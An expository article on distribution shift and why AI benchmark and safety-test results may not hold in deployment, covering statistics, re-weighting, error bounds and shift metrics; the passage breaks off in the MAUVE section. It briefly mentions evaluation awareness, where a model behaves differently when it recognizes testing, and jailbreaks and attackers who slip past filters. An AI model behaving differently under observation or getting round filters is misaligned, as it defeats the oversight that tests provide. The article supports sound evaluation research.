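# Distribution Shift Between Training, Benchmarks and Deployment: Effects on Test Validity and AI Safety

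## What distribution shift is and why it matters for tests

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases an AI system was trained or tested on and the cases it handles in use. In statistics, a distribution describes which cases occur and how often. Developers train a system on one distribution of inputs, test it on a second, and release it to users who supply a third. When these differ, a system that does well in tests can do badly in use, and a safety measure that worked in the laboratory can stop working even though no one has changed it.

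For example, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested three large language models (LLMs, systems that learn to produce text from very large collections of it) on ten everyday medical scenarios written with a panel of doctors. Given the full scenario and working alone, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. The researchers also randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK either to consult one of the models or to use their usual methods at home. People with a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than people using their usual methods.

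The usual tests did little to predict this. Bean and colleagues also scored the models on 236 matching questions from MedQA, a test set of medical licensing questions, and found topics where a model scored above 80% while people using that model scored below 20%. Simulated patients, played by another language model, did better than real people, but their success at naming conditions in a given scenario was unrelated to the human participants' success. The trial ran in late 2024 and newer models know more medicine, but it is unclear whether that would help, because much of the failure came from how users and models communicated. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed.

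Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, broke down this fall of about 60 points. Replacing the doctors' text with single messages from patients lowered accuracy from 95% to 83%, and moving to a conversation of several turns lowered it to 64%. The remaining 30 points, down to 34%, came from what people did with the advice, since the user rather than the model gave the final answer. The figures come from one trial, and the split between the first two steps depends on their order. Still, roughly half of the loss came from a shift in the inputs, which a better benchmark could reproduce. The other half arose after the model had answered, so no set of test prompts would reveal it.

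### Three distributions and three gaps

The training distribution is the set of cases a system learned from. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a rule for scoring them, and those cases make up the benchmark distribution. The deployment distribution is the set of cases the system encounters in use. Any two of these distributions can differ, and the consequences depend on which two.

A gap between training and deployment threatens the system's behaviour. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the average error of a model f in use as

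R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + Δ(f),

where P is the training distribution, Q is the deployment distribution and Δ is the price of moving from one to the other. More data from P gives a better estimate of R_P and leaves Δ unknown. One common source of a large Δ is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. Suppose some incidental feature agrees with the correct yes-or-no answer in 95% of training cases, and the feature that really settles the answer is harder to learn. A model that relies on the shortcut is right 95% of the time, both in training and on any benchmark collected in the same way. If the agreement falls to 50% in use, the model is guessing.

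A gap between benchmark and deployment can invalidate what people infer from a score, even if the model behaves just as its training would lead one to expect. *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data* distinguishes between using benchmarks to compare methods and using them as imperfect proxies for the real world. The gap most directly undermines the second use.

A test that differs from real use is a poor guide to how a model will perform there, and it can underestimate the model as well as overestimate it. An earlier study had reported that ChatGPT Health recommended too low a level of care in 51.6% of emergencies, using a test that forced the model to answer with one of four letters and forbade clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave a single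 asthma case to five other models in two formats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended the right level of care in 0 of 25 runs when it had to answer with a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer in free text. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. On the original study's 60 cases, the advantage reversed, with free-text answers to patient-style messages scoring 78.7% and the original prompt scoring 81.8%. Some of that difference may come from the scoring, because judges had to translate prose back into four categories.

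The more closely test cases resemble the training data, the less generalization a high score requires. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched published training data from the language model Olmo 3 for items that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They found at least one such duplicate for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition programming tasks, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. In a separate experiment, they trained models on rewritten versions of some questions from the reasoning benchmark MuSR, at about the rate at which such duplicates occur naturally. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points on MuSR questions that had no duplicate in the training data. Across their experiments, the gains mostly did not carry over to related benchmarks, but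 the check for MuSR is weak because Olmo 3 scored near chance on the comparison test.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Statisticians classify shifts by what changes and what stays the same. If x is an input and y is the correct answer or outcome, then p(x) is how often each input occurs, p(y) is how often each outcome occurs, and p(y|x) is the chance of an outcome given the input.

In covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. For example, a filter that flags dangerous requests might err on 2% of short messages and 20% of long ones. On a benchmark with nine short messages for every long one, its error rate is 3.8%. If half of the messages in deployment are long, the rate rises to 11%, even though neither the filter nor the correct label for any given message has changed.

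In label shift, p(y), the frequency of each outcome, changes, while p(x|y), the distribution of inputs for a given outcome, stays the same. Suppose 80% of people with flu and 10% of people without it have a cough. In a winter week when 20% of a clinic's patients have flu, two in three of those who cough have it. In a summer week when 2% of patients have flu, about one in seven of those who cough have it. The symptoms of flu haven't changed, but a rule that diagnoses flu in every patient with a cough is right about most of those patients in winter and wrong about most of them in summer.

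In concept shift, p(y|x) changes, which can happen even when the inputs look the same. For example, a change in tax law can make last year's correct answer about whether an expense is deductible wrong, even though the question is worded the same way.

*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) adds sub-population shift, in which the groups within the data stay the same but their proportions change. The filter example is also a sub-population shift, with short and long messages as the groups. Real shifts often combine several kinds, and naming a shift means assuming that some part of the distribution has not changed. Zhao thinks the most common mistake is to name the shift without checking that assumption. For instance, someone who re-weights an old test to match a new mix of inputs assumes that p(y|x) has not changed.

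For classifiers that choose between two answers, Zhao presents a bound by Ben-David and collaborators that shows what would have to be true for good performance to carry over:

error in use ≤ error on the training distribution + ½d + λ*.

d measures how far the two sets of inputs differ in ways the kind of classifier in question can detect, and λ* is the lowest combined error that any single classifier of that kind achieves on both distributions. Developers can sometimes reduce d by making the model represent the two sets of inputs similarly, but they cannot reduce λ* this way. If the right answers have changed between the distributions, no single classifier does well on both, however similar the inputs look.

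Training data contain no information about the right answers for a kind of input that never occurs in training. Two possible worlds could have the same training examples but different right answers for those inputs, and a system that learned only from the training data must be wrong in one of them. Generalizing to new cases therefore always requires some assumption about how they relate to the old ones.

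### Why language models blur the boundary

Researchers call an input in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution if it comes from a different one. This distinction is fairly clear for a classifier trained on one hospital's X-rays but much less clear for a language model, partly because of how developers build language models.

Developers train a model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of web pages, books and computer code, and picks up language and facts along the way. Developers then train it on instructions paired with good responses. After that, they use feedback, such as comparisons between pairs of answers, to make it more likely to give answers that people prefer. These later stages teach the model to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. The developer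 tests the model before release and may publish the results in a document called a system card.

Each training stage has its own distribution. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, point out that an input can resemble the data from one stage but not another. For example, a coding request in an unusual format may resemble plenty of pre-training text but none of the instruction examples. The model then has the knowledge but fails to follow the instruction, which requires a different fix than missing knowledge would. The same reasoning applies to safety, because a model can understand a request in a form that its safety training never covered.

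Outsiders usually cannot check which case they are in. For Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one model, Anthropic describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public internet information, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. Without a sample of that mix, nobody outside the company can be confident that a given prompt is new to the model. Zhao notes that broad pre-training makes many settings less foreign to a model, but also allows it to look robust merely because a benchmark resembles something in its training data.

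This difficulty affects how researchers design experiments. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), a study of the limits of generalization, needed inputs that were certainly out-of-distribution. The researchers started with a small model trained from scratch on simple AI-written stories, which they expected to contain no spelling mistakes, and then added typos to the inputs. Even typos would be in-distribution for a commercial model trained on much of the internet.

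### External validity

The deployment distribution of a chatbot is just as hard to specify, because it lies in the future. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, treat this as a problem of external validity, the degree to which a test result holds in the setting a claim is about. They distinguish it from construct validity, which concerns whether a score measures what its name suggests. For example, a model can accurately predict how long employees stay in a job without measuring their diligence. They use internal validity to mean whether the evidence supports the stated relationship within the setting studied.

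Mukundan and colleagues argue that although anyone can define a probability distribution over all possible conversations with a language model, this does not show that future conversations will follow it. Records of past conversations do not show this either, because what a user types next depends on the user's choices, the model's last reply, the design of the interface and the user's task. A new model gives new replies, which lead users to type new inputs. A claim such as "the model errs in 2% of cases" therefore needs a further assumption that connects the tested cases to future ones. Mukundan and colleagues conclude that where no one can justify that assumption, a benchmark average cannot serve as a guarantee for the intended use.

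This conclusion is narrower than it may first appear, because they accept that a bounded workflow, such as a tool that reads one type of form in one office, may have inputs regular enough to model. For open-ended uses, they recommend testing specific scenarios, stating explicitly which tasks, populations, languages and tools the evidence covers, and monitoring after release. One could reply that a company with millions of logged conversations can sample them, and that next month's users will mostly resemble last month's. This reply still depends on an assumption, which is consistent with their argument, but later data can check it, and an estimate can be useful without being guaranteed to be right.

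Making a test bigger does not solve the problem, because extra prompts from the same source do not make the sample more representative. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists a large enough sample and a representative one as separate requirements for a safety evaluation. Existing safety tests seldom address representativeness. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 cover only risks the designers had defined in advance. Only five fell into the category of known but neglected problems, where the reviewers place distribution shift. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the resulting mismatch between pre-release tests and real-world behaviour the "evaluation gap".

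### Measuring safety under shift

Safety robustness is the degree to which a safety property, such as refusing dangerous requests or telling the truth, persists when the inputs or the setting change. Even the format of a test can affect measured safety. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports differences of about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats. A separate complication is evaluation awareness, in which a model recognizes that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result.

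Many safety measures depend on detectors that flag harmful requests or answers. Some detectors are language models. Others are probes, small classifiers that take as input a language model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing text. A detector learns from labelled examples, so it has its own training distribution, and distribution shift can affect it even when it does not affect the model it monitors.

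Two measures of detector quality are common. The false negative rate is the share of harmful cases that a detector misses. If it misses 8 of 100 harmful requests, the rate is 8%. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

After a distribution shift, a high AUC on the new data shows that a detector can still tell harmful messages from harmless ones, but not that the alarm level chosen on the old data still works. Suppose a detector gives harmful messages scores spread evenly between 6 and 9, gives harmless ones scores between 3 and 5, and raises an alarm above 5.5. It catches every harmful message. If every score drops by 3 in long conversations, harmful messages there still score higher than harmless ones, so the AUC within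 those conversations remains a perfect 1, but five in six harmful messages now fall below the alarm level.

### Shift and attack

In the examples so far, inputs changed for reasons unrelated to the system's weaknesses, as when patients write vaguely. But in an attack, someone chooses an input because it makes the system fail. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, similarly divides the inputs of deployed systems into those that resemble the held-out test cases, those that come from a different distribution, and those that are adversarial changes in phrasing.

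Under ordinary shift, the natural measure is the average failure rate over the inputs people actually send, but against an attacker it is the worst case among the inputs the attacker can find. Suppose a filter misses one in 1,000 harmful requests as ordinary users phrase them, which may be acceptable for ordinary traffic. An attacker who tries 3,000 independent variations, each with the same small chance of success, has a 95% chance of getting at least one through, and can then reuse it.

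Protection against attacks does not imply protection against natural shift, or the reverse. A formal guarantee against attack needs a threat model, which specifies what the attacker is allowed to change, and Zhao observes that natural shift may not have one. For example, a guarantee that covers any change of three words in a prompt does not cover an honest user who writes in another language. But attacks and natural shift can overlap. *At the Edge of Understanding* treats jailbreaks, prompts written to get a model past its safety training, as a form of out-of-distribution input. Once a successful jailbreak circulates online, people copy it, and it becomes part of the deployment distribution.

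## From a test score to a rate in use

A failure rate is an average over a particular mix of cases. It depends on how often the system fails on each kind of case and on how common each kind is:

overall rate = sum over all kinds of (share of cases × failure rate on that kind)

Suppose a language model misbehaves in 0.1% of ordinary chats and in 2% of agent tasks, which are jobs done in several steps with tools such as a web browser. The developer's test contains 95% chats and 5% agent tasks, so the measured rate is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2% = 0.195%. After release, chats make up 60% of the work and agent tasks 40%, so the rate is 0.60 × 0.1% + 0.40 × 2% = 0.86%. The overall rate is more than four times as high as in the test, even though the rate for each kind of work is the same. If the agent tasks in use are also harder, and the model misbehaves in 3% of them, the overall rate rises to 1.26%.

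| | Share of test | Share of use | Failure rate in test | Failure rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 95% | 60% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Agent tasks | 5% | 40% | 2% | 3% |
| All cases | 100% | 100% | 0.195% | 1.26% |

Even with 100,000 cases from the test mix, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.17% to 0.22%, far below the rate in use. NIST, the US standards agency, addresses part of this problem in AI 800-3 (2026). According to the news site ExecutiveGov, the document distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on a fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on a broader population of similar questions). The rate in use is a third quantity, because users' questions may not be similar to the benchmark's.

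### Splitting the gap into mix and behaviour

The rates of 0.195% and 1.26% differ by 1.065 percentage points. If the mix changes first and the behaviour second, the mix accounts for 0.665 points and the behaviour for 0.40. In the opposite order, the rise in agent failures from 2% to 3% adds only 0.05 points, because agent tasks make up 5% of the test, and the mix accounts for the other 1.015. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because a change in how the model handles agent tasks affects the overall rate more when those tasks are common.

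Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid choosing an order by comparing behaviour on a shared distribution, which gives most weight to cases that are common in both settings. If a case has frequency p(x) in one setting and q(x) in the other, its frequency in the shared distribution is proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)). In the example, that gives 89% chats and 11% agent tasks, and the gap splits into three parts:

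- moving from the test mix to the shared mix, with failure rates as in the test: 0.110 points
- moving from the test's failure rates to those in use, on the shared mix: 0.108 points
- moving from the shared mix to the mix in use, with failure rates as in use: 0.847 points

The shared distribution is also a convention. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the division between the two mix terms can be somewhat arbitrary, but they found that their broad conclusions did not depend much on the exact formula.

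The decomposition is most useful for choosing a remedy. Cai and colleagues tested it on models that predict from US census data whether a person has a job, using shifts whose causes they knew. When the training data contained too many people aged 25 or under, re-weighting it raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. When the training data contained nobody older than 25, most of the loss in accuracy came from the last step, from the shared mix to the target mix. Re-weighting can't make up for age groups that are missing from the data, so the researchers added data from all ages, and accuracy rose from 66% to 73%.

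A third model scored 70% in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. Here the decomposition attributed much of the drop to a change in how a person's characteristics relate to employment. The researchers had left education out of the data, and Marylanders tend to be better educated. A new model trained on West Virginia data that included education scored 70% in Maryland.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates the error in forecasts of a model's behaviour into error due to changed prompts and error due to an unrealistic test environment.

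### Re-weighting a test to match use

A developer who knows the mix in use can correct a test score without running the test again. Importance weighting multiplies each test result by

w(x) = p_deploy(x) / p_test(x),

which is how many times as common the case is in use as in the test. A chat gets a weight of 0.60/0.95 = 0.63 and an agent task gets 0.40/0.05 = 8. The weighted average of the test results then estimates the rate in use, here 0.86%. It cannot arrive at 1.26%, because the method assumes covariate shift, and the failure rate on agent tasks has changed too.

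The frequencies of real prompts are unknown, so practitioners often estimate the weights with a classifier. They pool equal numbers of test and deployment cases and train the classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a case probability e of coming from the test, the case's weight is (1 − e)/e, a formula that *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) applies to simulated and real customers. In the example, an agent task has a one-in-nine chance of coming from the test, so its weight is again 8. This method needs deployment inputs but no record of whether the model failed on them.

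Re-weighting changes a test score little when the new weights are close to the original ones or when failure rates are similar across categories. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) re-weighted the results of 15 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The best model scored 79.7% with every subject weighted equally, 79.6% with subjects weighted by their number of questions, and 77.6% with double weight on 23 quantitative and scientific subjects. The ranking of the models stayed the same.

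The effect can be much larger for safety, because some kinds of harmful request are far more common than others. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the safety benchmarks they reviewed rely mainly or solely on pass-or-fail proportions. They propose multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how often such requests occur in real use. They estimated that frequency from WildChat, a public set of about a million ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share between April 2023 and May 2024.

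Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, refused similar shares of a benchmark's sexual requests (81%) and its violent or extremist ones (85%). But sexual requests were over seven times as common in WildChat. By this method, an estimated 1.15% of all queries are sexual requests that the model does not refuse, compared with 0.12% for violence and extremism. The calculation assumes that the model refuses real requests in a category as often as it refuses the benchmark's, although real ones may be milder or worded differently.

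#### Missing overlap and high variance

Importance weighting fails completely without overlap, that is, when some cases occur in use but never in the test. If the test had contained only chats, p_test would be zero for agent tasks and their weight would be undefined. The estimate would stay at 0.1% no matter how the developer weighted the chats.

When overlap exists but is thin, the trouble is variance, because a few cases carry most of the weight. The usual measure is the effective sample size:

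ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

With 1,000 test cases, the example has 950 chats with weight 0.63 and 50 agent tasks with weight 8. The weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to about 3,579, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/3,579, or about 279.

An effective sample size of 279 is still too high here, because the heavily weighted cases also fail most often. The standard error of the weighted estimate is about 0.8 points, nearly as large as the 0.86% failure rate being estimated. About 133 cases drawn directly from use would give the same precision. The developer can expect one failure among the 50 agent tasks but has a 36% chance of seeing none, and each failure adds 0.8 points to the estimate.

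The developer can make the weights less uneven by raising them to a power between 0 and 1. Taking square roots raises the effective sample size in the example to about 804, but lowers the expected estimate to 0.40%, less than half the true 0.86%. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) notes that the best power depends on things the analyst does not know, including how severe the shift is. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) instead supplements the expensive labels with cheaper scores, but its variance formula still contains the squared weights. If the developer can run new tests, it is simpler to run more agent tasks, because a test with 600 chats and 400 agent tasks needs no weights.

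A large effective sample does not prove that overlap is adequate. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* treats overlap as adequate when the effective sample is more than 10% of the actual sample. A test with only chats would pass this check at 100%, since every chat has the same weight, even though it misses all the agent tasks.

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tried to estimate the quality of one language-model configuration from answers logged from another, weighting each answer by how much more likely the new configuration was to produce it. Stabilizing the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% to over 80% of the actual sample size, but the method still ranked pairs of configurations correctly only 47% of the time. For configurations that differed meaningfully, only 19% to 49% of the logged answers resembled those the new configuration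 typically gives. Generating fresh answers and scoring them with a calibrated automatic judge got 94% of the rankings right. Re-weighting answers is harder than re-weighting kinds of prompt because there are far more possible answers, but in both cases a large effective sample size doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate.

### A bound on the error in use

Importance weighting estimates the error in use. Learning theory instead tries to set a ceiling on it, without assuming that the right answers stay the same. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the bound for two-answer classifiers that Zhao restates:

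target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

The source is the distribution that supplied the labelled data, and the target is the one where the classifier is used. Any two classifiers of the kind in question disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest difference between those two fractions for any such pair. As before, λ is the lowest combined error of any single classifier of that kind.

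The proof compares the classifier with the one that achieves λ, which serves as a reference:

1. On the target, the classifier errs no more often than the reference errs plus how often the two disagree.
2. Their disagreement on the target exceeds their disagreement on the source by at most half the divergence.
3. On the source, they disagree no more often than the sum of their two error rates.

Adding these up gives the bound. A version for finite samples has an extra term for sampling error.

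The running example shows how loose the bound can be. If we count each misbehaviour as a classifier's error, and two classifiers of the same kind disagree on every agent task and nowhere else, then they disagree on 5% of test cases and 40% of cases in use. Half the divergence is therefore at least 35 points, which makes the upper bound on the error in use at least 35.2% plus λ, while the true error is 1.26%.

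*Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) explains why the bound often gives no usable number for neural networks. Estimating λ requires labels from the target, and someone who has those labels can measure the error directly. Computing the divergence requires a search over every pair of networks, and a practical search may miss the worst pair, which makes the estimate too low to serve as a ceiling. The sampling term grows with the flexibility of the classifier and can exceed 100% by itself for a modern network.

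Breitholtz and Johansson listed 25 bounds of this type and found that none of the papers proposing them had computed the whole bound. They then computed four bounds for two image tasks, recognizing digits and reading X-rays, under conditions that favoured the theory. All four exceeded 100%. Some became informative when the researchers used part of the training data to set a reference network, because the bound then had to account only for how far further training moved the network from that reference. The tightest bound they could compute from the available data used importance weights, and therefore assumed overlap and covariate shift.

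Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, replaced the search over all pairs with a single classifier, called a critic, trained to agree with the model on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. The bound assumes that the model's disagreement with the true labels rises no more, from source to target, than its disagreement with the critic. This is often more believable than assuming a small λ, because the true labels are not chosen to make a particular model fail, but checking it still requires target labels. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) adds that the bound's accuracy depends on how well the disagreement is estimated, so a poorly trained critic can make the bound too low.

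### Variables that nobody recorded

In the census example, education was missing from the data, and its effect looked like a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Task length can cause the same problem with the agent tasks. Suppose the model fails on 1% of short tasks and 5% of long ones, and long tasks make up a quarter of agent tasks in the test but half in use. The failure rate on agent tasks rises from 2% to 3%. A developer who records task length can weight by it and get an overall failure rate of 1.26%. Without task length, weighting only by whether a case is a chat or an agent task gives 0.86%, and the developer can't tell from the weighted data that this is 0.40 points too low.

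Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, identify two ways in which this happens with text. Some variables lie outside the text, such as who wrote it. Others are in the text but disappear when a model turns it into numbers. Their method adds a margin for both to the usual adjusted estimate:

worst-case error = adjusted estimate + ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

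Two of these quantities come from the data. σ is the typical error in predicting failures from the recorded variables, and ν is the square root of the average squared weight. The other three describe the omitted variables. C_Y is how much they would help to predict failures, C_D is how much they would add to the spread of the weights, and ρ is how strongly these two effects are correlated.

In the example, σ is 0.044 and ν is 1.89. Task length gives C_Y = 0.088, C_D = 0.55 and ρ = 1, so the margin is 0.0040, which equals the missing 0.40 points. Calculating those last three values requires data on task length. Weighting also shrinks the effective sample by a factor of ν², from 1,000 to 279, so thin overlap increases both the variance and the potential bias.

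Lin and colleagues tested the method on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. They used its results on MATH, a set of competition problems, to predict its performance on two altered versions. One version changes surface details such as the numbers, and the other changes the logic needed for a solution. The standard adjustment overestimated performance on both, and by more when the logic had changed. The researchers calculated the weights with simpler language models, whose output showed almost complete overlap between MATH and the version with altered logic. The weights therefore could not correct for the change in logic.

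In this experiment the researchers had the answers for the altered problems, so they could find the margin that matched the true score. Without such answers, an analyst has to assume a strength for the omitted variables. Lin and colleagues suggest leaving out a known variable, measuring the effect, and using it as a guide to the unknown ones. When they trained models to minimize the worst-case error, the best value of ρ × C_Y × C_D was about 0.06 on hate speech and about 0.8 on sentences rated for emotion. In the running example, those values would give worst cases of 1.4% and 7.5%. The method is therefore better for finding how strong an omitted variable would have to be to overturn a conclusion than for estimating a single rate in use.

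### Rare harms and clean results

For severe harms, a test often finds no failures at all. Kaur calculates how far such a result should shift belief between two possibilities: that the harm rate is p, or that it is some lower, acceptable rate rp. The chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ if the rate is p and (1 − rp)ⁿ if it is rp. To multiply the odds of the higher rate by τ or less, the test needs approximately

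n ≥ −ln τ / (p(1 − r))

independent prompts. With r = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, a clean result makes the higher rate ten times less likely relative to half that rate. This takes 458 prompts if p is 1 in 100, and 460,514 if p is 1 in 100,000. A harm at the lower frequency would still occur about 100 times a day in a service with 10 million conversations a day.

The right τ depends on how bad each kind of error would be. A regulator who initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay, needs τ = 0.01, which doubles the number of prompts.

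AdvBench, a public benchmark of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough to test for harms that occur once in 100 prompts if τ is 0.1, but a τ of 0.01 requires 915 prompts. For rarer harms, a clean result is weak evidence, because a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of passing all 520. Showing that one model is safer than another takes more prompts than checking a single model. Kaur estimates that a tester needs about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%.

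These numbers hold only if the prompts are independent, but benchmark writers often produce many variations on one template. If the prompts come in groups of ten and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones.

The rate also depends on whether prompts or responses are counted. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which found harmful responses for four of 328 prompts, or 1.2%. The company sampled five responses per prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%. Testing each prompt only once can miss harmful responses, since *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that repeated sampling can produce unsafe outputs from models that had seemed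 safe.

Special estimators can measure rates that are too low for ordinary sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion by breaking a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, if one in ten cases reaches a first level of severity, and one in ten of those reaches the next, six such steps give an estimate of one in a million without testing millions of random cases. The estimate still applies only to the distribution of prompts that the analyst started with. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) used a related method to estimate how often 12 models consume extreme amounts of computing resources, and the estimates varied substantially between prompt distributions.

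A test with no failures is also evidence only about the distribution tested. Suppose the developer in the running example draws 520 cases from the test mix and sees no failures, which happens 36% of the time. The developer can then be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.57%. That bound holds for the test mix, where the rate is 0.195%, but not for the mix in use, where the rate is at least 0.86%. Kaur gives the extreme case, in which all the harm comes from a kind of input that is almost absent from the test but makes up nearly all of use.

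Part of the claim can still hold under an assumption about how the two distributions are related. If the failure rate on each kind of case stays the same and no kind is more than eight times as common in use as in the test, the rate in use is at most eight times the rate in the test. The developer's ceiling then rises from 0.57% to 4.6%. The factor of eight needs its own evidence, and Kaur's comparison of benchmark prompts with ordinary users' prompts suggests that the two can differ greatly.

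## Measuring how far real prompts are from test prompts

Developers can check part of the assumption that test results carry over to real use by comparing a sample of test prompts with a sample of real ones. The same comparison can alert them to shift after release. Several metrics measure the difference between the two samples. The LENS study, *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026), compares four of these metrics with the performance of 81 models.

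### Two-sample tests and classifiers

A two-sample test checks whether two samples could plausibly have come from the same distribution. The analyst chooses a tolerable rate of false alarms, often 5%, and computes a statistic that grows as the samples diverge. The p-value is the chance of getting a statistic at least that large if the distributions were identical. A p-value below the chosen rate counts as evidence that the distributions differ. If the p-value is higher, the test has found no difference, but one may still exist, because tests on small samples often miss real differences.

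Classical tests work well on single numbers, such as the length of each prompt. For richer data, *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) recommends training a classifier to tell the samples apart, as practitioners do to estimate importance weights. The analyst pools equal numbers of prompts from each sample, holds out a random subset, trains the classifier on the rest and measures its accuracy on the held-out prompts. The expected accuracy is 50% if the samples come from the same distribution.

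If the two sets of prompts do not differ, a classifier's accuracy at telling them apart on n held-out prompts varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). With 1,000 held-out prompts, any accuracy above 52.6% is significant at the 5% level. With 100,000, the threshold falls to 50.3%, so a large company will find a significant difference between almost any two months of traffic. The accuracy is therefore more informative than the p-value.

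In the running example of chats and agent tasks, a classifier given only the kind of task does best by labelling every chat "test" and every agent task "use". It correctly labels the 95% of test cases that are chats and the 40% of cases in use that are agent tasks, for an average accuracy of 67.5%.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried the method on papers from a machine-learning conference. With about 200 held-out papers, a small neural network detected the difference between the categories "Bayes" and "Deep" in every trial. When both samples came from "Bayes", it gave false alarms in 0.2% of trials. An analyst can also see where the samples differ by reading the cases that the classifier labels most confidently.

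The method misses any difference that the classifier cannot learn. A more flexible classifier can learn more differences, but it needs more training data, which leaves less for measuring its accuracy. The classifier may also rely on a difference that does not matter. If every benchmark prompt ends with a full stop and most users leave it out, accuracy will be high even if punctuation has no effect on the model under test.

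### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs no trained classifier. It starts from a kernel, a function that scores how similar two items are. For text, analysts usually apply the kernel to embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* gives the formula, which in words is

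MMD² = average similarity within sample A + average similarity within sample B − 2 × average similarity between A and B.

Suppose two cases in the running example have similarity 1 if they are of the same kind and 0 otherwise. The average similarity is then 0.905 within the test, 0.52 within use and 0.59 between them, so MMD² is 0.905 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.59 = 0.245.

*Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) gives an equivalent definition of MMD that explains its name. MMD is the largest difference between a function's average values on the two samples, across all functions in a class determined by the kernel. With a suitable kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. Many kernels have a width, which sets how close two embeddings must be to count as similar. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) describes a common choice of width, the median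 distance between all pairs of observations.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab have two complaints about kernel tests. An MMD² of 0.245 is hard to interpret, unlike an accuracy of 67.5%, and the analyst must choose the representation in advance. If the embedding gives nearly the same numbers to a harmless question and a dangerous variant of it, MMD will barely change when prompts shift from one to the other.

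### MAUVE

Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, designed their score to compare machine-written text with human text, but it works on any two collections. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute an embedding for every text in both samples.
2. Group all the embeddings into clusters.
3. Count the share of each sample that falls in each cluster, which gives two histograms.
4. Compare each histogram with a series of blends of the two, plot the results as a curve, and take the area under it.

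The last step uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one distribution approximates another. The divergence becomes infinite if one sample has texts in a cluster where the other has none. Comparing each histogram with blends of the two avoids this. The final score ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means the histograms are identical.

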